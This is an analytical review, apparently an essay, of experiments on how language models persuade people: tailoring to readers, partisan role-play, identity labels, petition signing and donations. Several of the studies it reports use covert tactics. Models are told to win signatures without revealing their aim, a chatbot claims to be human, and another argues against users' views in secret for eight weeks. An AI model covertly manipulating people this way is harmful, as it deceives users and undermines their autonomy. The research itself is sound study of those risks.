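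Two other groups had six-turn conversations with GPT-4, which also had their personal details. The model argued directly with one group and used *motivational interviewing* with the other, a counselling technique in which questions lead people to find their own reasons for change. No group had a conversation without personal data, so the experiments can't separate the effect of using the data in a conversation from the effect of having a conversation instead of reading a message. Even with personal data, the direct conversations did no better than the generic message, and the interviews were often the least persuasive condition.

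An analysis of the texts suggests one reason tailoring made so little difference. Argyle and colleagues converted each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then plotted the results. The full texts of the generic and tailored messages formed separate clusters, but when GPT-4o reduced each text to a one-sentence summary of its main argument, the summaries overlapped heavily. The researchers welcomed this because it meant that differences in argument quality wouldn't distort the comparison. It also means that GPT-4 mostly changed the wording of the argument, so a farmer and a nurse probably read much the same one. The result therefore can't rule out a benefit from giving them different arguments.

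In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had already found little gain from messages that a language model tailored to particular readers. Argyle and colleagues see their result as further evidence that tailoring has at most a small effect, but their study would almost certainly have missed a gain as small as the 0.43 points in *Levers*. Given the precision of the largest *Levers* comparison, which had about 25,600 participants, a study would need roughly 43,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting such a gain.

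### Donation appeals for the right and the wrong reader

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) compared generic fundraising posts with posts tailored to the reader and posts tailored to someone quite different, in two experiments with 658 and 642 American participants. It did not forbid writers from mentioning the reader's group.

Posts were tailored by age, gender, politics and religiosity, which gave 24 profiles such as "older, male, right-leaning and religious". GPT-4.5 and human writers had to match their tone, language and message to one of these profiles, and could highlight values that the audience would relate to. Posts with a false profile were written for someone with the opposite characteristics to the reader, so an older, religious, right-leaning man would see a post meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman. Each participant saw six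 posts of up to 280 characters for six cancer charities, then divided a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves.

Correctly tailored posts raised significantly more money than generic ones in the second experiment but not in the first. In the second, tailored posts received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for posts with a false profile. The gain over generic posts was about a quarter of a cent.

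Caffier and colleagues think tailoring worked better in the second experiment because the human writers were now addressing people like themselves. In the first, students and graduates in the behavioural sciences had written for all 24 profiles. This is plausible for the human posts, but it can't explain an improvement in the model's posts, which the researchers reused from the first experiment. The reported gain averages over human and model writers, and the test for a difference between them wasn't significant, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from GPT-4.5's tailoring.

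The false profiles are more informative about identity. Participants also rated how persuasive each post was, from 1 to 7. In the second experiment, GPT-4.5's generic posts averaged 4.94, its tailored posts 4.93 and its posts tailored to a false profile 4.55. In the first experiment too, using the wrong profile lowered ratings, and using the right one did not significantly raise them. For human-written posts, none of these differences was significant in either experiment.

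Readers rated posts tailored to a different sort of person lower than generic posts, but they rated posts tailored to themselves no higher. GPT-4.5 must therefore have changed something that readers noticed. It is unclear from these data which mismatch put them off, since a false profile usually changed age, gender, politics and religion together. The donation results only partly support this pattern. In the first experiment, posts tailored to a false profile received less money than correctly tailored ones, but in the second they received no less than generic posts.

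Because of this asymmetry, an experiment without a generic message can overstate the benefit of matching. Suppose a researcher writes one message for conservatives and another for progressives, then compares people who read the message for their own side with people who read the other. On the ratings above, the researcher would report that matching added 0.38 points on the seven-point scale. But matched messages did no better than a generic one, so the whole difference came from mismatched messages doing worse.

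### Why some experiments find larger gains

Other researchers have reported clear benefits from tailoring. *On the conversational persuasiveness of large language models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 with personal data about its opponent did better than human debaters in short debates. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz and colleagues, 2024) and *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found advantages for messages matched to the reader's personality. These results conflict less with the small *Levers* gain than they seem to, partly because the researchers measured different things.

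A comparison with human opponents includes more than the effect of personal data. The advantage of a model with data over a human can be split into two parts:

$$E_{\text{model, data}} - E_{\text{human}} = (E_{\text{model, data}} - E_{\text{model}}) + (E_{\text{model}} - E_{\text{human}}).$$

A personalized model's lead over human persuaders combines the gain from personalization with the advantage the model has without personal data, which can be large. Suppose that advantage is 5 points, near the lower end of the range in the later comparison with expert persuaders, and personalization adds 0.43 points. The personalized model then beats the humans by 5.43 points, but only 8% of that lead comes from personal data. Measuring the effect of personalization therefore requires comparing the model with and without personal data.

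Salvi and colleagues also reported their result in odds, which are easy to mistake for probabilities. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If the probability is $p_0$ in one condition and the odds in another are $R$ times as high, the new probability is

$$p_1 = \frac{R p_0}{1 - p_0 + R p_0}.$$

In a hypothetical case where 30% of people come to agree more after debating a human, doubling the odds with a personalized model would raise that share to 46%, not 60%. If the starting share were 5%, doubling the odds would raise it to 9.5%.

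Neither number gives the persuasive effect in points. Suppose the additional 16% of people each move one step on a five-step scale, which is 25 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and everyone else answers as before. Average agreement then rises by about 4 points. Doubling the odds sounds like an enormous effect, but it could be similar in size to the effects Argyle and colleagues measured.

Ratings of persuasiveness measure what readers think of a message, which may differ from how it affects their opinions or behaviour. In the donation experiments, the correlation between a post's rating and the money it received was only 0.34 in the first and 0.38 in the second. In the second experiment, tailored posts raised more money than generic ones, but their ratings were not significantly higher for either kind of writer. Caffier and colleagues note that several of the earlier positive findings rested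 on ratings. Even if those findings are sound, they may not show how much tailoring changes political opinions.

Studies with small samples can disagree even when they all measure the same effect. Suppose the true gain is 0.43 points and many teams run experiments that have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference. An estimate would have to be at least 1.4 points to reach significance, so the roughly 9% of teams that found a significant gain would report one more than three times its true size. The rest would find no significant effect or, very rarely, a significant loss. This may partly explain the mixed record, but it can't explain a gain that appears reliably in large samples.

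The kind of data a model has about the reader matters most for identity appeals. A lively message written for an extravert is tailored to a personality trait. Most extraverts don't think of extraverts as their side, and few would trust a speaker more for being one. Even a large and reliable gain from personality matching would therefore be little evidence about appeals to party or religion. Data on a reader's party can also leave out how much that party means to them. Someone who votes Conservative out of habit and someone who has spent twenty years delivering the party's leaflets may give the same answer to a question about party support.

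The *Levers* prompts distinguished strong from moderate supporters, but most of the information the models had about readers in all these experiments came from a survey that took a few minutes. Argyle and colleagues suggest that some harder-to-get information might work better, or that background information may persuade only when it helps create a bond between two people. A chatbot's record of months of conversation with someone might show which groups they belong to, which they are proud of and which they have recently fallen out with. Those details would be much more useful for an identity appeal than a survey answer.

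## Experiments in which the model speaks as a member of a political group

A model can be given a reader's party without speaking as a member of it. The most direct test of what speaking as a member adds is the partisan role-play experiment that Hackenburg and colleagues published in July 2025. They had GPT-4 write political messages in the voice of a Democrat or a Republican, and ran the experiment in late 2023 with 4,955 American adults, about half from each party.

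The messages covered vaccine mandates, whether American elections are rigged, and the deportation of illegal immigrants. GPT-4 argued both sides of each issue as a Democrat and as a Republican, so it sometimes defended deportations as a Democrat and vaccine mandates as a Republican. It also wrote messages from an instruction that assigned no role, and eight political consultants wrote messages from the same instruction. Each participant read one message per issue, always from the same kind of author, and then rated their support for the position. A control group gave ratings without reading any messages.

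Besides imitating a partisan without open party cues, GPT-4 had to choose arguments that such a partisan would find persuasive. The treatment therefore combines a faint in-group signal with something close to moral reframing. GPT-4 aimed for 187 words in every message, the average length of the consultants' messages, so role-play had no advantage in length. (Messages of equal length can still contain different numbers of claims.)

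### What a matching voice added

A message is "aligned" if GPT-4 wrote it in the voice of the reader's own party and "misaligned" if it used the other party's. Hackenburg and colleagues reported their results as differences in support for three fixed statements, such as "elections in the U.S. are rigged". A positive number means that readers supported the statement more after the aligned message than after the misaligned one. The aligned message was therefore more persuasive if it argued for the statement, but less persuasive if it argued against it.

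With that convention, aligned and misaligned messages differed by +1.71 points when arguing for the statements and −0.58 points when arguing against them, so the aligned voice did slightly better in both cases. Compared with GPT-4 playing no role, the differences were +1.23 and +1.28, so the aligned voice did slightly better when arguing for the statements and slightly worse when arguing against them. None of the four differences was statistically significant.

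The table reverses the signs for messages against the statements, so a positive number always means that the aligned voice was more persuasive.

| Position argued | Aligned minus misaligned | Aligned minus no role |
|---|---|---|
| Elections are rigged | 4.26 | 2.55 |
| Elections are not rigged | −0.55 | −2.44 |
| Deportations are a good solution | 1.21 | 1.48 |
| Deportations are not a good solution | −1.41 | −1.06 |
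| Vaccine mandates are a good response | −0.34 | −0.34 |
| Vaccine mandates are not a good response | 3.69 | −0.33 |
| All messages for the statements | 1.71 | 1.23 |
| All messages against the statements | 0.58 | −1.28 |

Averaged over both directions, the aligned voice outperformed the misaligned one by 1.1 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 2.7 (calculated from the published p-values). Its advantage over GPT-4 with no role was almost zero, with an interval from −1.5 to 1.5. A large benefit from this kind of role-play therefore looks unlikely, but a gain of about one point would fit the data.

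Two of the comparisons for single issues survived a correction for the number of tests. The aligned voice beat the misaligned one by 4.26 points when arguing that elections are rigged and by 3.69 when arguing against vaccine mandates. These gains can't simply mean that GPT-4 wrote better in one of the voices. Write $E_{Dr}$ for the effect of the Republican voice on Democrats, and so on. With equal numbers of readers from each party, the comparison is

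$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(E_{Dd} - E_{Dr}) + (E_{Rr} - E_{Rd})\right].$$

If the Republican version of an argument were 3 points more persuasive for everyone, $E_{Dr}$ and $E_{Rr}$ would both rise by 3 and the increases would cancel out. The result can be positive only if a voice works better on its own side than on the other.

However, the vaccine result doesn't show that an in-group voice helps, because the aligned messages against mandates did no better than messages with no role. The misaligned ones must therefore have done about 4 points worse. Similarly, a false profile lowered ratings of the donation posts, but a correct one didn't raise them. The rigged-election messages are the best candidate for a real gain, because the aligned voice also beat GPT-4 with no role, by 2.55 points. But that difference was not significant after the correction, and the aligned voice did 2.44 points worse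 than GPT-4 with no role when it argued that elections are not rigged.

Both exceptions involve positions associated with the Republican party. The aligned voice did better than the misaligned one by an average of 3.1 points across the three Republican positions, but did worse by an average of 0.8 points across the three positions associated with Democrats. Nobody predicted this pattern, and it rests on only six numbers, so it needs to be tested in a new sample before anyone tries to explain it.

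The comparison with the consultants' messages is less useful for judging the effect of identity. On the positions associated with Republicans, GPT-4's messages beat the consultants' by 4.9 to 6.7 points in the aligned voice, but also by 3.4 to 6.3 points with no role. Most of the advantage therefore did not come from speaking as a partisan. All eight consultants were Democrats, which may explain why they argued badly for the other side.

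### Whether readers received the signal

After each message, participants said which party they thought its author supported. They identified the party GPT-4 was imitating only 46% of the time. The null result may therefore mean either that people don't respond to in-group signals or that most participants didn't notice them.

How poor a score of 46% is depends on the number of possible answers, since guessing would give 50% with two options and 33% with three. But a reader can also ignore the voice and infer the party from the position, since an argument for deportations sounds Republican whoever makes it. GPT-4 argued every position in both voices, so a reader who did this would be right exactly half the time. A score of 46% is about what one would expect if most readers did this and a few chose neither party.

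This also complicates the comparison with GPT-4 playing no role. If readers can infer which side an author is on from the position argued, a message written without a role also contains an identity cue. A Republican who reads an ordinary argument against vaccine mandates may assume that a fellow Republican wrote it.

Some invented figures show how much a weak signal could hide. Suppose that 46% of readers named the intended party, 27% named the other party and 27% named neither. With an aligned message, 46% would believe that the author was on their side, and with a misaligned one, 27% would. If the voice works only through this belief, then

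$$\text{observed difference} = (0.46 - 0.27) \times g,$$

where $g$ is the gap in persuasion between an author whom readers take for one of their own and an author whom they take for an opponent. An observed difference of 1.1 points would imply a gap of about 6, and the interval for $g$ would run from about −2 to 14. If all the wrong answers named the other party instead, aligned messages would have convinced fewer readers that the author was on their side than misaligned ones did, and the experiment would contain no usable in-group signal at all.

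Comparing readers who guessed correctly with those who didn't would not solve the problem. People who like an argument may be more likely to think its author is on their side, so the guess could be a result of persuasion instead of a cause.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest two reasons why GPT-4 might have been a poor mimic. It may not have represented each party's views accurately, or training on human feedback may have led it to write as a single stereotyped Republican, whom real Republicans found off-putting. Later work on other models gives some support to the first idea. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compared three models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots. The models mostly answered policy questions like people near the political centre before this training, and much more like strong Democrats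 afterwards. A model with that leaning might be worse at imitating a Republican voice, although survey answers are not the same as prose style.

GPT-4 is also an old model, and a newer one might portray a partisan more recognisably. The instruction to avoid party cues limits the finding at least as much. Hackenburg and colleagues included it because earlier research had found such cues persuasive, and they note that a real influence operation could use them openly and might get larger effects. Their experiment is good evidence that GPT-4's hints of partisanship added little persuasive power in 2023, but weak evidence about open claims of membership such as "I'm a Republican too".

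### A design that would separate the explanations

Researchers could measure the effect of an explicit party label by adding one to randomly chosen copies of a fixed message. They would also have to write each message in both a neutral and a partisan style, then ask readers which party the author supported. If the partisan style did not make a message more persuasive, the answers would help show whether readers had missed the author's party or had recognized it without being swayed.

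If nearly everyone remembers the label and it still adds nothing, in-group signals don't persuade people in that setting. If the label adds several points and the partisan style adds none, GPT-4's writing signalled party membership poorly. If the partisan style persuades even readers who see no party label and don't guess the party, the gain probably comes from the values and arguments in the text rather than the author's membership.

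The issues would need to be chosen carefully, because a Democrat who argues for deportations may strike other Democrats as a fake, or as unusually credible for going against the party line. Issues on which the parties have no settled position would avoid this, and would also prevent readers from inferring the author's party from the argument.

Judging by the precision of the role-play study, such an experiment would need about 16,000 participants under the same design to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 1.2 points over GPT-4 with no role. It would need fewer if it measured opinions before the message as well as after it, which the role-play study didn't do.

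### Labels that are hard to miss

Some recent experiments do give readers an explicit cue. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), some participants read a short message implying that ChatGPT was biased towards the opposing party before it tried to correct a mistaken belief. The correction changed their beliefs 28% less than it did for participants who read a neutral message, and they pushed back more during the conversation.

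This is the clearest sign so far that a model's perceived political side can matter. It fits the theory of motivated reasoning fairly well, since people argued back more when they thought the model was on the other side. But most of the persuasive effect remained, so facts from a supposed opponent still persuaded people. The cue was also an accusation of bias, which is more damaging than a plain statement of membership. If people treat an unlabelled chatbot as neutral and mostly trust it, an in-group label may add little.

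Other researchers have built chatbots that openly speak for a party, though mainly to improve relations between the parties. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), one prompt told a bot to represent the views of a consumer who identifies as a Democrat, without pretending to be human. The prompt also told it to tell stories, admit its own side's mistakes and mention shared values where they fit naturally. Even if the bot had changed people's views on policy, these other instructions could have contributed to the change along with the party label.

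*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,983 Democrats and Republicans. A Democrat, for example, might hear from a chatbot that took the perspective of a Republican who shared their opinion on the issue. This is a sensible way to change what people think of the other party, but a persuader using an in-group signal would want the opposite kind of speaker, one who belongs to the reader's party and disagrees with the reader on the issue. Someone could adapt either of the experiment's chatbots to play that role.

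The most precise null results concern whether the model identifies itself as human, rather than as a member of a political group. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which a chatbot running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to identify itself as a human or an AI. The experiment had 5,198 participants, some of whom watched a video instead of chatting.

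The chatbots raised support for immigrants' access to benefits by 0.363 on a five-point scale, or about 9 points out of 100. Claiming to be human made a difference of 0.00 immediately and 0.018 after five weeks. The interval for the immediate result rules out a gain of more than about 1.6 points out of 100. However, participants who doubted the claim would have received no identity signal, so this could be another case in which the signal didn't reach participants.

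An experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* doesn't have that weakness. Researchers added a label stating that the chatbot was an AI, and 97.8% of the people who saw it remembered it correctly. Support for the policy rose by 13.1 points with the label and by 12.6 without it. After adjustment, the difference was 0.06 points, with a 90% interval of about 2 points either way, so the label had no detectable effect.

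The label experiment establishes that a speaker can be plainly unlike the reader and still persuade, which counts against the strongest version of the similarity principle. But it would be a mistake to extend this result to political parties, because people have no long history of disagreeing with chatbots over taxes or immigration, as they do with the opposing party. Many participants who saw no label had also probably guessed that they were talking to an AI.

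### When a model shares the reader's opinion

The similarity principle should apply to shared opinions as well as shared groups, although the two are different. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 British adults discuss a topic such as space exploration or higher taxes for the rich with GPT-5 for three to five minutes. They randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the proposal and to behave like an extravert or an introvert.

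Participants rated a model that shared their opinion as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive, but they changed their opinions more after talking to a model that disagreed with them. Whether the model's personality matched theirs made no difference to how much their opinions changed.

The difference in opinion change is partly to be expected, since a model that already agrees with someone has little to persuade them of. Eder and colleagues doubt that the limits of the scale kept people from moving further, because only 3% had started at the end of it. Another problem is that people's answers vary from one survey to the next, and someone who gave an unusually strong answer the first time will tend to give a milder one the second. This drift looks like persuasion after a conversation with a model that disagrees, and like resistance after one with a model that agrees. Everyone in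 the experiment talked to a model, so there was no control group to show how large the drift was.

The lesson for identity appeals is that people can come to like and trust a model more without changing their opinions. To test whether that trust helps the model persuade them, it would have to agree with someone on several issues and then disagree on the one where it is trying to change their mind.

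Simulations seem to support the similarity principle more strongly, but they deserve little weight. For the master's thesis *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, Roy (2025) gave language models 18 invented personas and had them try to persuade one another. For nearly all the models, beliefs shifted more when the personas had more in common. The measure ignored direction, so a simulated reader who moved away from an argument counted as much as one who moved toward it. The similarity groups also differed in more than how alike their members were. The least similar personas included a Ghanaian fisherman and a Russian AI researcher, while several of the most similar were Japanese software engineers. Finally, the models may be reproducing an idea common in their training text, that people trust others like themselves, whether or not real readers behave that way.

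### Arguments from the other side's position

Real readers seem to change their views less when a model argues against their own party's usual position. Aldahoul and colleagues had 1,523 Americans consider proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Before some of their answers, participants talked for three minutes with a model that had been instructed to argue a side, or with one that discussed the topic naturally. The instruction to argue a side increased the shift towards that side by 10.6 percentage points. Models that discussed the topic naturally had no detectable effect.

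When a model's position went against the participant's party, the effect was 6.1 percentage points smaller than when it didn't. The researchers had predicted equal effects, and in their pilot the difference had run in the opposite direction. The difference remained statistically significant after correction when they pooled all the conversations, but not when they analyzed the instructed and natural conversations separately. They say the result should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

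Nobody told the participants the model's leaning, so an explicit label can't explain the gap. They may have inferred the model's side from its arguments, as readers probably did in the role-play experiment. Or they may have already known their party's position and been reluctant to leave it, whoever was speaking. Coppock's flat-tax experiment left the same ambiguity, because Republicans moved further than Democrats towards a policy that was already Republican. In both cases, the speaker's message and apparent side change together.

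The sources a model cites can also signal a political side. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) built a bot that tried to correct people's beliefs about political facts in the weeks around the 2024 American election. It predicted which news outlets each participant would prefer and drew on articles from ten left, right and centre outlets. People who saw its messages moved 0.35 points towards the truth on a five-point scale, compared with 0.10 for people who saw only other participants' answers.

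Participants moved further when the bot cited outlets with different political leanings than when all its sources leaned the same way. Proma and colleagues suggest this is because agreement across party lines makes people less defensive. If so, a persuader might do better to show that both sides accept a fact than to cite only the reader's own side. But the researchers grouped the messages afterwards rather than assigning sources at random, and only 241 cases had mixed sources, against 962 with a single leaning. A message with mixed sources must cite at least two outlets, while one with a single leaning may cite just one, so the extra movement could come from having more evidence. A study could remove that difference by citing two outlets every time and randomly choosing whether they lean the same way.

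## Experiments that measure actions instead of opinions

Apart from the donation posts, the experiments so far measured what people thought after meeting a persuader, not what they did. Someone can agree that farmers should treat pigs better and still not sign a petition about it. Facts may help persuade people to agree, while their sense of who they are may matter more in getting them to act. If so, experiments that measure opinions understate the persuasive power of identity appeals. This would also matter for AI debate, where a judge's verdict might resemble either an opinion or an action.

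In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults in two experiments. Each participant rated their support for a real petition on a seven-point scale, talked to a model by text and rated the petition again. A pop-up window then let them sign it, which meant giving their name and email address to the petition's website. The petitions included calls to end the suffering of mother pigs, to oppose facial recognition and to let people seeking asylum work. The researchers told the models to get participants to sign without revealing that they were trying to persuade them. A control group talked to a model about a neutral topic, such as recycling.

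In September 2025, the researchers tried a wide range of prompts on 8,000 people. They also measured donations and how long people kept up a repetitive clicking task that earned the campaigning organisation 3 pence per click. In March 2026, they compared eight strategies, assigning about 1,000 people to each and 2,000 to the control group.

| Strategy | What the model tried to do |
|---|---|
| Issue information | Give new facts, evidence and expert findings about the cause |
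| Impact information | Show how one person's action leads to measurable results |
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and moral outrage with vivid descriptions of injustice |
| Identity labelling | Describe the participant as someone who turns values into action |
| Commitment escalation | Move from shared values to a stated intention, then to a pledge |
| Anticipated regret | Have the participant imagine how they would feel if they did nothing |
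| Implementation intentions | Agree when, where and how the participant would act |
| Combined | Choose freely among the other seven, or use none of them |

In the March experiment, the conversations raised the share of people who signed by an average of 19.7 percentage points. Issue information was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for winning signatures, with an increase of 16.2 points. The combined strategy had the largest increase, at 23.7 points.

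### Identity labelling and party signals

*Identity labelling* means telling people that they are the kind of person who acts. A model might write "you're clearly someone who stands up for what you believe in" to make signing seem natural for such a person. The strategy draws partly on *"Helping" versus "being a helper"* (Bryan, Master and Walton, 2014), which tested whether young children help more when an adult invites them to be a helper.

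Identity labelling doesn't have to include an identity appeal. "Someone who stands up for what you believe in" could describe a Conservative churchgoer or an atheist who votes Labour, and neither could tell from it whose side the model is on. The partisan role-play that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, by contrast, should appeal to one party's supporters and might put off its opponents.

A model can turn the label into an identity appeal by adding a group, as in "you're a trade unionist, and trade unionists don't stay silent". It could also add an in-group signal by claiming to speak for the union. But none of the eight strategies centered on the participant's party, religion, class or region.

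Issue information raised signing the least, by 16.2 points, and the combined strategy raised it the most, by 23.7 points, so the effects of identity labelling and emotional activation must each lie between those figures. Identity labelling therefore beat issue information by at most 7.5 points. The combined strategy's result doesn't show how much identity labelling contributed, because the model could have used any of the seven techniques and may have used different ones with different people.

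Chance also accounts for some of the spread. With about 1,000 people per strategy, the standard error of each signing rate is at most 1.6 points. If all eight strategies were equally good, the gap between the best and worst would still average up to about 4.5 points. A gap of 7.5 points would be unusual, so there is probably some real difference between the strategies. But comparing identity labelling with any one other strategy would reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more, or slightly less after adjusting for people's initial support, which is too imprecise to rank most of the strategies.

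The experiment shows that issue information is no longer the most effective strategy when the outcome is a signature, but it doesn't show that identity appeals are the most effective instead. Issue information was the least effective strategy, but its effect was still about four-fifths of the average.

### Changing minds and mobilizing supporters

Conversations that changed opinions more did not reliably win more signatures, and the correlations between the two effects were only 0.05 and 0.18. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues argue that changing someone's mind and getting them to act are different processes that affect different people. They say information persuades people who aren't yet convinced, while the conversations increased signing mainly among people who already supported the petition.

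For example, suppose 60 out of 100 people already support a petition, and a conversation raises the signing rate by 30 percentage points among them and by 5 among the other 40. The campaign gains 20 signatures, 18 of them from supporters who needed a push rather than a new opinion. A persuader who spent the conversation arguing that the cause was good would have told most of these new signers something they already believed.

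Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers measured opinions. They counted people as supporters if their initial rating was above 5 on the seven-point scale. Someone who started at 6 could rise by only one point, and someone who started at 7 couldn't rise at all, but both could go from not signing to signing. Opinion change would therefore have been concentrated among the unconvinced even if supporters had found the facts just as compelling. This limit doesn't explain why issue information produced fewer signatures than the other strategies, since random assignment gave each strategy a similar mix of supporters and others.

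Noise in the estimates also makes correlations look weaker than they are. If $a$ is the share of the variation in the opinion effects that is real rather than noise, and $b$ is the same share for the signing effects, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{a \times b}.$$

If both shares were one-half, a figure chosen only for illustration, a true correlation of 0.36 would appear as 0.18, and a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.4. A modest link between changing people's minds and getting their signatures is therefore still possible, but a strong link is less likely.

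For identity appeals, the difference between the two tasks matters more than the ranking of the strategies. The theory of motivated reasoning predicts that an in-group signal helps by making hostile readers less inclined to argue back, but someone who already supports the petition has little reason to do so. A group appeal might still get them to sign, but it would have to work differently, perhaps by making them feel that others in the group expect it. For example, "Most of your union branch has signed this" could prompt a member who has agreed with the cause for years to sign. Such an appeal could have no effect on opinions and a large effect on signatures, but these experiments didn't test that.

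Groups can also affect who comes across a petition. *L’IA allunga le petizioni online, ma non porta più firme* (2026), an article from the Italian news agency AGI, describes a study of 1.5 million petitions on Change.org. After the site introduced an AI writing tool, petitions became longer but were no more likely to reach ten signatures. This doesn't contradict the experiments, because the tool helped people write petitions and didn't talk to potential signers. Isabel Corpus, the study's first author, said that people more often arrive at a petition because a person or organisation they trust has shared it. This influence couldn't appear in the experiments' results, because the researchers had brought every participant to the petition.

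### Donations to Save the Children

Donations are another way to measure action. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that their models moved political opinions further than professional canvassers did. They also compared the two at raising money for Save the Children. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. After a conversation of about ten minutes, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

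The researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to use impact information, meaning concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves. Compared with a control group, the model raised 21.3 pence more per person and the canvassers raised 6.6 pence more, a difference of 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1).

Most of this lead came from larger gifts. The model raised the share of people who gave anything by 6 percentage points more than the canvassers did. Since nobody could give more than £1, those extra donors account for at most about 6 of the 14.7 pence. The rest must have come from people giving more than they would have given a canvasser. As with the petitions, much of the model's success seems to have come from people who were already willing to do something.

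The result also complicates the idea that information is good for changing opinions and bad for prompting action. Issue information may have performed poorly because people needed different facts, not fewer. A count of claims doesn't distinguish issue information from impact information, even though "millions of children go hungry" is a reason to care about the charity and "your £1 will pay for three meals" (an invented figure) is a reason to give. Hackenburg and colleagues chose impact information because it had worked well in the political action experiments.

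However, the experiment doesn't show how much of the model's lead came from impact information. The model and the canvassers differed in many other ways, including how fast they could write, and no group talked to the same model with a different prompt. To isolate the effect of the strategy, the researchers would have had to assign some participants to a version of Claude that used impact information and others to one that used, for example, identity labelling.

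They did ask participants to rate their partner on seven possible mechanisms, which match the first seven strategies in the table. The model scored higher than the canvassers on all seven, including identity labelling. The largest differences were 15.0 points out of 100 for implementation intentions, 12.6 for commitment escalation and 10.3 for impact information. These ratings alone do not show that the model used every technique better than the canvassers did, or that its skill at identity labelling contributed to its success.

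The ratings can't support that conclusion, because donating may have influenced them, just as changing one's mind may influence ratings of argument strength. Someone who has just donated 80 pence, for example, has a new reason to think of themselves as a person who acts on their values. Donating could therefore raise ratings of all seven mechanisms, even if the model had used only one. Impact information was the one technique in the model's instructions, yet it did not show the largest difference, which is another reason for caution. Claude may have added planning and commitment on its own, or participants may not have distinguished between the techniques.

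Similar ratings are more useful in the March petition experiment because the researchers randomly assigned the strategies. They could check whether people in the identity-labelling group gave higher ratings for identity labelling than people in the other seven groups did. This check shows whether participants noticed a strategy, but not whether the strategy caused them to sign.

To test whether the donation effect lasted, the researchers gave participants a new £1 bonus and another chance to donate about four and a half months later. Neither the earlier conversation with the model nor the one with a canvasser had a detectable effect on how much people gave.

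### Labelling what persuaders said

Researchers can label the messages instead of relying on participants' impressions. In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, Petrova, Sokol and State (2026) studied 1,017 online conversations in which one person asked another to donate to Save the Children. They used language models to sort 10,600 messages from the persuaders into 41 strategies, plus labels for ordinary conversation such as greetings. The broad categories of strategy explained very little of the variation in who donated, with a pseudo-$R^2$ (a rough measure of how well a statistical model fits yes-or-no outcomes) of about 0.015.

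Donation rates differed for some strategies. When a persuader tried to make the other person feel guilty, 33% donated, compared with 56% in the other conversations. When the persuader offered something in return, such as matching the gift, 72% donated, compared with 52% otherwise. But the strategies weren't assigned at random. A persuader may turn to guilt because the other person is already reluctant, or offer to match a donation after the other person has agreed to make one.

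The label closest to an in-group signal is "unity", the psychologist Robert Cialdini's term for appeals to a shared identity. Persuaders rarely used it. The 43 replies to unity appeals were slightly less positive than replies to all strategies, averaging 0.23 compared with 0.37 on a scale from −1 to 1. With so few replies, chance could easily produce this difference, and a less positive reply doesn't necessarily mean a smaller donation.

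## Evidence from everyday use and field trials

In most of these experiments, people read long arguments because researchers paid them to take part. In one study, Chen and colleagues kept everyone on the page for at least 30 seconds. Such conditions may favour information over identity appeals, because ten facts about a carbon tax take a minute or more to read, while "I'm a conservative too" takes only a second. Someone glancing at a phone might read only the identity appeal.

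In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) adds that people who volunteer for persuasion studies may not hold their views strongly. He also cites a campaign that used chatbots to text voters before the 2026 US midterm elections, in which only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied.

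A campaign's effect depends on how many people engage with a message as well as how much it persuades them. Let $r(s)$ be the share who engage, where $s$ again marks whether the message carries an in-group signal. The average effect on everyone the campaign contacts is then

$$F(s) = r(s) \times E(n, s).$$

Suppose a conversation moves people by 10 points. At a response rate of 1.7%, the average effect across everyone who received a text is 0.17 points. If an opening line from a fellow conservative raised the response rate to 2.5% but made the conversation no more persuasive, the average would rise to 0.25 points, an increase of almost half. A survey experiment would not detect this gain, because all its participants take part in the conversation. The opening line could also lower the response rate, since a stranger who texts people claiming to share their politics may look like a scammer.

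Tadepalli concludes that the success of AI persuasion in studies doesn't carry over to the real world, but his evidence from the election is thin. Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated advertisements and still did worse than polls predicted in key races. But advertisements differ from conversations, and an election result has too many causes to reveal the effect of one campaign tool. Scarce attention also makes persuasion more expensive, but not impossible. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, compared with $100 with traditional campaign methods.

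### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

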